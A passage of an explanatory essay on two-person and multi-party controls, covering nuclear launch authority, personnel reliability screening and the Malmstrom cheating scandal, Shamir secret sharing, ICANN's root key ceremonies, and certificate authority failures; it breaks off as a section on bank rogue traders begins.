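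The exception leaves out a dangerous case, launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, on the evidence of satellites and radar. American presidents' advisers have long disagreed about it. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé attacked it in the *Washington Post*. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. A second decision-maker who saw the same false warning would probably make the same mistake. Waiting is a better remedy, and submarines that survive an attack make it possible. Defenders of the present system reply that a president can already wait, and that having both options deters an enemy better.

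There is also a constitutional dispute over the president's authority. The Congressional Research Service regards it as inherent in his role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that it also reflects statutes, including one that lets him direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the military. Legislation can remove only the powers that come from statute, not those that come from the Constitution.

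Neither 2025 bill has moved far. Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* shows that the House sent the Markey–Lieu bill to committee the day it was introduced in January 2025, and records no action since. PolicySoup lists Peters's bill as in committee too.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the question urgent again. In April more than 200 organisations and experts condemned President Trump's threat that "a whole civilization will die tonight" in a statement published by Human Rights Watch, *More than 200 Organizations and Experts Call for an End* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Congress Must Restrain the Trump Administration from Nuclear Weapons First Use* (2026), thought the administration was alluding to nuclear first use. In May Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear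 escape'*, appealed to officials as well as Congress, which comes close to asking officials to do what Schlesinger did.

In June both chambers voted to direct the president to withdraw from the hostilities with Iran, the first time they had done so since the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The earlier votes failed to stop the war, and the House voted a third time in September (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, 2026). That month the Pentagon was working to give the president more nuclear options, according to testimony by its undersecretary Elbridge Colby (published by Klippenstein in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, 2026).

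### What a second key depends on

A Minuteman crew cannot launch with one key, whatever its commander wants. The bills would add no such hardware. If a president ordered a first strike without the vote or the certificate, the missiles would still work, and the law would prevent the strike only if officers refused the order. They would need to know that the approval was missing and trust that the Air Force would not treat them as it treated Hering.

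The second person also needs enough time to object and a source of information that the first person does not control. It helps if the first person cannot promote or dismiss the second. A junior officer in a launch capsule has few of these advantages, but the launch switches are 12 feet apart, so a commander who goes mad cannot launch anything by himself.

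## Screening and watching people with dangerous access

Two officers in a launch capsule can check each other only if both are sober, sane and loyal. The Pentagon therefore has a personnel reliability program, which screens people before they work with nuclear weapons and keeps assessing them for as long as they do. The Energy Department has a similar program for the civilians who build the weapons and handle weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Unlike locks, which work the same way whoever is holding the weapon, these programs try to identify dangerous people before they do harm.

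### Getting certified and staying certified

The Department of Defense sets out its rules in the manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended in 2022). Missile crews and others with both access to weapons and technical knowledge of them hold "critical" positions, while crane operators and drivers, who have access but not the knowledge, hold "controlled" ones. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification, and neither does the president, but wing commanders and submarine captains do.

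A candidate goes through these steps:

1. Investigators check the candidate's background, more deeply for a critical position, and repeat the check every five years.
2. Medical staff trained for the task go through the candidate's health records and can call for a mental health consultation.
3. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person.
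4. The candidate takes a drug test and has to show the ability to learn the job.
5. The official certifies the candidate in writing.

The official must then keep observing that person's behaviour. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and agrees to let officials see their medical, police and credit records. If a problem comes up, the commander can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year. Permanent removal requires written reasons and a second official's agreement. People can return if the problem goes away. Someone removed for alcohol abuse, for example, first needs intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

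The Energy Department created its Human Reliability Program in 2004 by merging two older schemes. A supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and security staff each assess the employee, and the program repeats most of this process every year. Employees also face random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor can take someone off the work at once, and an employee who loses certification can ask for a hearing.

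In 1990 the Pentagon's programme covered about 66,500 people and permanently removed fewer than 4 percent of them a year, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The programme removed people for reasons such as drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health, and removal did not count as a punishment.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reported that the programme covered only 10,603 people by the end of 2016. The arsenal had shrunk, and the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate standard that governs who may carry a gun on duty. Another 36,464 people were certified under that standard, but some of them guarded bases with no nuclear weapons, so adding the two figures overstates the nuclear workforce.

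### Five dangerous people among 50,000

Suppose that 50,000 people have dangerous access and that five of them would do something terrible if they got the chance. Suppose also that a screen catches 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the screen's accuracy.

Suppose 50,000 people are screened and five of them are dangerous. The screen will catch four or five of those five, but it will also flag 2 percent of the other 49,995, which is about 1,000 innocent people. Someone it flags therefore has roughly a 1 in 220 chance of being dangerous. Even a screen that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a thousand would produce about 50 false alarms for every four or five real cases.

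Giving everyone flagged a second test helps. If it is equally accurate and its errors have different causes, about 20 innocent people and four dangerous ones will remain flagged, but one of the original five dangerous people will have been missed.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. A commander can tolerate them if a flag means a conversation or a week on other duties. If a flag ends a career, people will hide their troubles from the screeners.

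The 90 percent is the hardest figure to believe, because nobody has a large group of known future saboteurs to try a screen on. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, note that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Some people also become dangerous long after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years, and had his employer's trust, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Criminals can also coerce an honest employee. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault needed two managers to open it, by holding the managers' families hostage. (A court later acquitted one of the managers of having been in on the robbery.)

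### What colleagues keep to themselves

The programmes rely on colleagues to report problems, because a commander sees a junior sailor for a few minutes a day, while the sailor's friends see him drunk, angry or in despair. But in 1992 the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear matters told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The rules at the time did not require such reports.

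GAO described two cases involving Navy men in the reliability programme. One man killed himself while on guard duty. He had talked to other servicemen about suicide and reincarnation, but they had not told his superiors because he was always "joking around". The other man's colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing anyone, but none of this reached his supervisors. He killed three people and then himself. The Pentagon responded by drafting a duty to report, with a warning that keeping quiet might call a person's own reliability into question.

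Requiring workers to report suspicious behaviour may not change much. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, all under such a requirement. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some members of his union to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it. In 2010 the authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

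Supervisors have their own reasons to keep quiet. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to move to another base, where other officers would be responsible for him. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. Army slang has a term, "packaged for export", for giving a poor performer a good review so that another command will take him.

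### Cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana runs a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2013 investigators searched the phones of three of its launch officers, whom they suspected of drug offences, and found answers to the monthly proficiency test. According to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message. One message included a photograph of a classified answer. The cheating may have started as early as November 2011.

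Published totals for the ICBM cheating investigation differ because the investigation kept growing, and because some count suspects while others count proven cases. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* gave the first total, 34. Two weeks later, Garamone's *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force* gave 90, though the Air Force later gave that figure as 92. Lowther, who served on the Air Force's inquiry, explains in *A year later* (2015) why it did not review every case.

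| Officers | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Suspects when the Air Force announced the case on 15 January 2014 |
| 90 or 92 | Suspects by 30 January |
| 98 | Cases by the time the inquiry reported |
| 88 | Cases the inquiry reviewed, after criminal investigators kept ten that involved classified material |
| 79 | Cases the inquiry found proven, leaving nine unproven |
| 100 | Everyone implicated by 27 March, including nine still under criminal investigation |

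The scandal implicated about half the launch officers at the base (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) puts the number at 89, about a fifth of the country's missile crew members.

None of the officers needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers treated a score of 95 as a failure. The inquiry's report, quoted by the Observer-Reporter, blamed leaders for demanding high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short.

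The case shows how peer reporting can fail across a whole unit. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 74 of the 79 officers had sent, received or asked for answers, and the other five had known and kept quiet. An officer who has taken answers from a colleague can hardly report him. Two-person control also relies on these officers to stop each other's mistakes. PBS reported that an official review in 2013, while the cheating was going on, had rated the nuclear force thoroughly professional.

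At the Department of Defense briefing, a reporter asked how the Air Force could know that officers at its other missile bases hadn't cheated too. General Stephen Wilson replied that he had asked every crew member to declare anything that might disqualify them, and that the evidence had not pointed to any base other than Malmstrom. That isn't very reassuring, because the same duty to declare had not exposed the cheating at Malmstrom.

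The wing's commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other leaders for poor oversight. Lowther reports that 16 officers lost pay and received reprimands, while most of the others got milder penalties. The Air Force first made the monthly test pass/fail, then replaced it with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty.

### When the paperwork took over

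The defense secretary ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014. According to GAO's later summary, they found that the reliability programmes had become focused on satisfying inspectors. On each visit, inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files to check the decisions of commanders and doctors. They could fault a commander for certifying someone after a routine eye test, even if that person had since worked without trouble. They also cited forms filled in with the wrong colour of ink. One person's mistake could cause a whole submarine or missile wing to fail the inspection.

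Commanders protected themselves by doing more than the rules required. Some suspended people for every off-base medical appointment, whether or not it could affect their work. Conscientious people then put off treatment, while others claimed to be stressed to escape an unpleasant shift. As a result, commanders learned less from the programme about who was fit for duty.

GAO had found the opposite problem in 1992, when it checked 54 files at one site. Six people had used drugs before they joined, and there was no record of why their commanders had accepted them. One had used marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. The rules gave commanders little guidance on how serious or recent such behaviour had to be, and GAO welcomed draft rules that set firmer criteria and required written reasons. These changes were sensible, but written reasons also give inspectors more to criticize.

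After the 2014 reviews, the Pentagon reduced inspections from every 18 months to every 24 months. Inspectors now ask staff how they would handle specific situations, and Air Force inspectors open the files only if the answers are poor. The Department of Defense manual makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for judging fitness and forbids units to add requirements. Officials at one missile wing told GAO that people had become more comfortable admitting mistakes, but the wing had just been inspected, so these officials were not the most neutral source.

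One drawback of relying on commanders is that they have to fill the next shift and may like the person they ought to remove. Files at least let an outsider check whether a commander has been more lenient with a friend than with a stranger.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

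Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins probably sent the anthrax letters. Although the letters praised Allah, he had no sympathy for al-Qaeda. He had helped to develop a controversial anthrax vaccine, from which he earned patent fees, and an attack would make his work seem more important. They argue that he did not mean to kill many people, since he could have killed far more. If they are right, a check for ties to terrorists would have found nothing. But a panel that reviewed his psychiatric records after his death concluded that they contained enough to disqualify him, had anyone followed it up.

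The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators had traced the spores genetically to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The council did not judge the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. He remains the most likely culprit, but it would be a mistake to design a screening programme around his supposed motives.

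### Ten lessons from things that went wrong

Ivins is one of many cases in Bunn and Sagan's guide, which they wrote for managers of nuclear sites. It draws on banks, armies, spy agencies and bodyguards, and gives ten warnings:

| Warning | One of their cases |
|---|---|
| Don't assume your own staff are the exception | Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984 |
| Don't expect background checks to solve the problem | Smirnov's theft of uranium |
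| Don't assume that people will act on warning signs | Hasan's colleagues |
| Don't rule out conspiracies | Several insiders at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
| Don't rely on one safeguard | Testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-proof seal they tried, in about five minutes each on average |
| Don't ignore culture and grievances | Guards tired of false alarms let an elderly nun and two other protesters reach a uranium store in Tennessee |
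| Don't forget that insiders know the defences | Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent spying for Moscow, searched the bureau's files for his own name |
| Don't assume that people follow the rules | Managers at the same Tennessee site told guards in advance about mock attacks |
| Don't look only for malice | Ivins |
| Don't neglect plans for when prevention fails | The Fukushima reactor operators had barely prepared for a severe accident |

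These cases are all failures, and they were chosen because they were instructive. That is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. For example, the killing of Indira Gandhi by her own guards, one of whom was her personal favourite, shows that long service doesn't prove loyalty.

Cases chosen because they were failures cannot show how common a problem is or whether a warning sign predicts anything. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also worry somebody. If one in ten does, then acting on every worry in a workforce of 50,000 with five saboteurs would mean investigating about 5,000 people to find those five. The finding that 92 percent of the sabotage followed a dismissal, demotion or other setback at work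 has the same limitation, since most people who suffer a setback don't sabotage anything.

The cases also cannot show which remedy works. Some organisations with poor morale and propped-open doors have presumably had no disaster, and nobody wrote a case study about them. Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of nuclear theft. They want countries to pool reports of security incidents, as reactor operators already do with accidents. The pooled reports would include near misses and small failures, so they would be a much better guide to what usually goes wrong.

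### What removals prove

A programme that removes 4 percent of its people a year may be stopping disasters or removing people who would never have done any harm, and the rate would be the same either way. A fall in the rate could mean that recruits are better or that commanders are laxer.

*Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) examined one of the schemes that the Energy Department later merged. It found that generally fewer than 5 percent of each year's removals were related to loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability, so the total number of removals is a poor measure of threats averted. Most of the people removed had retired, been caught in a paperwork delay or held a job that the department had reclassified.

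GAO reports that in 2016 the Air Force re-examined 3,167 guards whom the Pentagon's programme had barred and found 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, eligible. Some of these reversals reflected recovery from injuries or changes in the rules rather than mistakes in the original decisions. The Air Force was also short of nuclear guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

A manager could test parts of a screening and monitoring programme, for instance by having someone show an agreed warning sign and seeing whether anybody reports it, but nobody will test a whole programme by giving unscreened people access to nuclear weapons and comparing the results. Bunn and Sagan recommend realistic tests but admit that they are difficult, because staff behave differently when they know about a test and may get hurt if they aren't told.

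The best argument for these programmes is that they take drunk or suicidal people away from warheads, which is worth doing even if those people would never have tried to misuse them. Commanders can see that benefit directly. Catching the rare person who plans something terrible is much harder, and the removal figures don't show that the programmes can do it reliably.

Screening and monitoring work best on problems that show before anyone gets hurt, among people who know each other well enough to notice. Colleagues have to believe that reporting a friend will get him help, and the unit needs enough trained people to manage without him. It also needs other safeguards against people the screening misses and against the commander who runs it.

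## Splitting cryptographic keys among many holders

No screening programme can guarantee that someone will stay loyal. Cryptographers have therefore found ways to divide a secret among several people so that no holder can use it alone. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, protects its most important key partly in this way, and it usually streams video of its staff using the key.

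### What a signing key does

A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A thief with the private key can sign any message, and nobody can tell the forged signatures from the owner's.

The Domain Name System (DNS) works like a directory, turning names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists where to find the directories for .com, .fr and the rest. Digital signatures let a computer check the answers it gets, and each level authenticates the keys of the level below. The root has no level above it to authenticate its key, so computers that check signatures must already have a copy of the root's public key. *Inside the Room* (2026), from ICANN, the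 non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, explains that if this chain of trust broke, attackers could send people to malicious sites without their noticing.

Secure websites rely on a second system, which uses organisations called certificate authorities. An authority checks who controls a site and then signs a certificate, a file stating that a given public key belongs to that site. Every browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts.

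### Sharing the number 7

A threshold scheme splits a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them, and no fewer, can use it. Adi Shamir published the best-known one in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 20 becomes 3. The person setting up the scheme, the dealer, picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Each holder gets one other point on the line:

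- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 × 1 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 3 × 2 = 13.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 3 × 3 = 16.

Two points determine a line. Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 3 in one step, so they go back one step from 10 and get 7. Holders 2 and 3 also see a rise of 3, so they go back two steps from 13 and get 7. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so they also find that the secret is 7.

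Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or 12 with a slope of 15, since 27 is 10 more than 17. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 pairs with exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely and holder 1 has learned nothing about which is correct.

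With ordinary whole numbers, a single share would reveal something about the secret. Holder 2 would know that the secret plus twice the slope is 13, so the secret would have to be odd. Modulo 17, the secret could also be even. For example, it could be 0 with a slope of 15, because twice 15 is 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

Real schemes use a prime number far larger than 17. To require three holders, the dealer draws a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

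The basic scheme doesn't detect false shares. If holder 1 hands over 11 instead of his real share, he and holder 3 will recover 0, and holder 3 won't know it's wrong. The dealer also knows the whole secret at the start. Once the holders combine their shares, whoever controls the computer they use can copy the result, so splitting a key protects it only if that computer can be trusted.

### The people who hold the root key

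ICANN keeps the root key at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. The root key signs only other keys. Verisign manages the key that signs the entries in the root zone.

Outside volunteers help control the root key. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, sets the thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Each site has seven "crypto officers", and three must take part before anyone can switch on a module. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them must take part to recover the backups if the modules fail.

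Only this second group uses a scheme like Shamir's. In routine use, the officers' smart cards activate a module that already contains the whole root key.

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone whose organisation is affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that operates the key. The volunteers undergo background checks and are unpaid, though they can get help with travel costs. ICANN can make an officer retire after five years, but it replaces at most one per ceremony so that the rest can pass on what they know. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current holders by name. The officers come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The seven people with recovery shares include residents of China, the Czech Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

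### A key ceremony

ICANN uses the root key about four times a year, at events it calls ceremonies. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* describes the procedure:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. At the site, participants take a module and a laptop out of locked safes. The officers use their own metal keys to open safe deposit boxes, which contain their smart cards.
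3. The administrator starts the laptop from a DVD that nobody can overwrite, and connects it to the module.
4. The officers' cards activate the module.
5. The laptop computes a fingerprint of Verisign's file and displays it as a list of odd words, beginning "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk". A Verisign employee, after proving who he or she is, reads out the words for the file Verisign sent. Everyone in the room compares the two lists.
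6. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

Everyone follows a published script, and witnesses initial each step and record the time. An outside auditor attends, and ICANN usually streams the event. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, logs and photographs.

Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, and under normal rules none may expire more than 180 days ahead. Someone who tricked the participants into signing a false key could therefore exploit it only for a limited time, though this limit would not apply to someone who stole an actual private key.

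### What the staff could do by themselves

The officers' cards stay in ICANN's buildings, in metal boxes whose keys the officers take home. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the boxes if the officers can't come and the current signatures are about to expire. Staff have to film the drilling. If nobody can reach either site, they may create a temporary root key somewhere else.

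Under the three-of-seven rule, ICANN's staff could still sign something on their own, but it would be slow and hard to hide, because an officer at a later ceremony would find a drilled box or a broken seal. The recovery shares give stronger protection, since the holders keep the shares themselves and five of the seven live outside the United States. But those holders can't act alone either, because the encrypted backups are in ICANN's safes.

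In 2008 the US government considered, among other options, a stricter design called *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, which would have divided the root key among several organisations. No single organisation could have produced a signature by drilling open safes, but several would have had to cooperate every time the key was used. ICANN instead runs both sites itself, and both are in the United States, where one government could order ICANN to open them.

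### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes misuse easier, and a high one makes it easier to get locked out. Suppose there are seven holders, and that each is corrupt with probability 1 percent and unavailable with probability 10 percent. (These figures are invented.)

Under a 3-of-7 rule, misuse takes at least three corrupt holders. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so if each holder independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or about 3 in 100,000. The chance of four or more adds almost nothing to this. A lockout happens if at least five holders are missing. If each independently has a 10% chance of being missing, the chance that exactly five are missing is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², and including six and seven brings the total to about 2 in 10,000.

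| Holders needed | Enough are corrupt | Too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 6.8 percent | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 in a billion | 2.6 percent |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 52 percent |

With four ceremonies a year, a 2.6 percent chance of failure would mean about one failed ceremony a decade. That would be a nuisance for routine signing, so ICANN might want a lower threshold there. Recovery should almost never be necessary, and if it failed ICANN could still create a new key, so a threshold of five has little downside.

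The misuse column is based on the assumption that each holder turns to misuse independently of the others, which is as doubtful here as it was for two officers in a launch capsule. Choosing volunteers from different countries and employers helps make them more independent. Many holders can also be absent at the same time, as happened at ICANN in 2020.

### Three lockouts

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth root key signing ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that a safe would not open. They found the fault during routine maintenance, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A reader commented under the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) that they were opening the safe to replace the faulty lock.

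The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reported that a locksmith took 20 hours to drill through the safe while staff guarded the room in shifts. It was the first delay in ten years. The delay didn't disrupt the internet, because earlier ceremonies had already signed the keys then in use, and the Virginia site had a complete second set of equipment.

Two months later the officers were available but could not travel. Without another ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). ICANN decided to hold the ceremony with its own staff, and four officers sent the staff their box keys in tamper-evident bags. The officers could watch on YouTube and object in a private chat. ICANN planned to sign nine months' worth of keys instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony soon.

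This was probably the right decision, but for a day ICANN's employees physically held everything they needed to use the root key. An organisation that has to keep operating will find a way to work without its key holders when they can't come. ICANN's key holders had at least agreed to the method and could watch it being carried out.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its leaders online. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three parts were required, so that no two trustees could conspire to read people's votes. Voting closed on 16 November, but one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so the association had to cancel the election and start again (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Yung resigned as a trustee.

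heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out. They have now switched to requiring two trustees out of three. With the invented figures above, that cuts the chance of a lockout from 27 percent to about 3 percent, but raises the chance of misuse from one in a million to 3 in 10,000.

A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, suggested requiring three out of five keys instead. Two colluding trustees still couldn't decrypt the votes, and the association could do so even if it lost two keys. On the same figures, the chance of misuse is about 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a lockout is 0.9 percent, both lower than with two out of three. The scheme requires two more trustees, which doesn't seem much to ask of a professional association.

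### Replacing the key everyone trusts

ICANN also replaces the root key from time to time, which is difficult because so many resolvers have to accept the new one. Resolvers are computers that internet providers and companies run to look up names for users.

The first replacement was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some did not yet have the new key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that ICANN had meant to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the manufacturer of the hardware modules was about to stop supporting them. It generated the next key in 2024 on modules from a different manufacturer.

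ICANN published the new key in January 2025. A resolver can automatically start trusting a new key after seeing it, properly signed, for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to react if a thief uses a stolen root key to introduce their own key. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had ICANN's new key.

ICANN made the switch on 11 October 2026. Four days later, it said the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The known problems were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a mail administrator whose older servers had stopped finding signed domains and a router owner whose firmware recognised only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old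 key on 11 January 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules its deletion for April.

The root key's power thus depends partly on the thousands of people who operate resolvers and never attend a key ceremony. If ICANN or a thief misused the key, these operators could stop trusting it, though they would need to discover the misuse and agree on a replacement.

### Any one of them will do

Certificate authorities have no such threshold among them. A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list, so one bad authority can impersonate a bank that has never dealt with it. This is the case in the top row of the table, and each authority added to the list increases the risk.

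In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT found that one weak password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers. The company kept its private keys in hardware security modules, which should have prevented copying, but the intruder didn't need to copy the keys because the modules signed whatever the servers sent. In a root key ceremony, people in the room check what the module is about to sign, whereas DigiNotar's servers sent signing requests automatically.

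DigiNotar noticed the false certificates in July, cancelled those it could find and kept quiet. In late August a user in Iran complained that he couldn't open Gmail in Chrome. Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into Chrome, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the false Google certificate, nearly all of them in Iran. Someone had probably been reading those people's email for weeks. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

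DigiNotar's silence made commercial sense as long as nobody found out. Site owners pay a certificate authority, but the victims of a false certificate usually have no dealings with it. Neither Google nor the Iranians could have known the certificate existed until someone used it against them.

### A list that anyone can check

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, and published it as an experimental standard in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack them.

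People can add to a log but can't change existing entries without being noticed. The log's software computes a fingerprint of each certificate, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the certificate. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint, which outsiders have already recorded. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so checking that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 of them.

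The logs helped bring down one of the largest authorities. In September 2015, Google found a certificate in them for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it as a test. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates. Further searches found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. Google then made Symantec log every certificate it issued, and early in 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more bad certificates in the logs.

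Symantec said the new case involved 127 certificates. Google's engineers thought that at least 30,000 were in doubt, because Symantec had let partner companies approve certificates without supervising them properly. Symantec called this exaggerated, but the browser makers could decide without its consent. Symantec had issued roughly 30 percent of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so the browser makers could not drop it overnight as they had dropped DigiNotar. They phased it out by the autumn of 2018 to give websites time to switch, and Symantec meanwhile sold the business.

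An authority now has to assume that somebody will find its mistakes, and that browser makers may put it out of business if it hides them. That is a much better incentive than DigiNotar had. But it leaves a few browser makers with enormous power over the authorities, which the logs don't limit. For example, Google was a victim of Symantec's mistakes, and it also investigated them and helped judge the company.

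### Eighteen months in plain view

The internet company Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had the private keys and could intercept a victim's traffic could have posed as the resolver, then read or altered the victim's lookups. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

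The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until outsiders reported them in September 2025, even though it runs logs itself and sells its customers alerts about new certificates. Cloudflare admitted that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. They also produced so many irrelevant warnings that it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Fina said that it had entered the wrong address during testing and that the private keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

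If Fina had been malicious, even an accurate log would have protected nobody for a year and a half. Certificate Transparency does not block false certificates, so it works only if owners check the logs for their own names, alerts are rare enough that owners will read them, and browser makers are willing to act.

Splitting a key works only if the holders would not conspire, can arrive in time, and can see what they are approving. Splitting is also easier when the key is rarely used. ICANN needs its officers about four times a year and can plan each visit months ahead, whereas a certificate authority has to sign all day.

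## Bank controls against rogue traders, and why they keep failing

A bank trader may commit the bank's money hundreds of times a day, so the bank can't gather three key holders for each deal. Banks therefore let traders act alone and have other people check the deals afterwards. Barings, Société Générale and UBS each lost more than a billion dollars on trades that the checkers had missed.

### What a trading desk does

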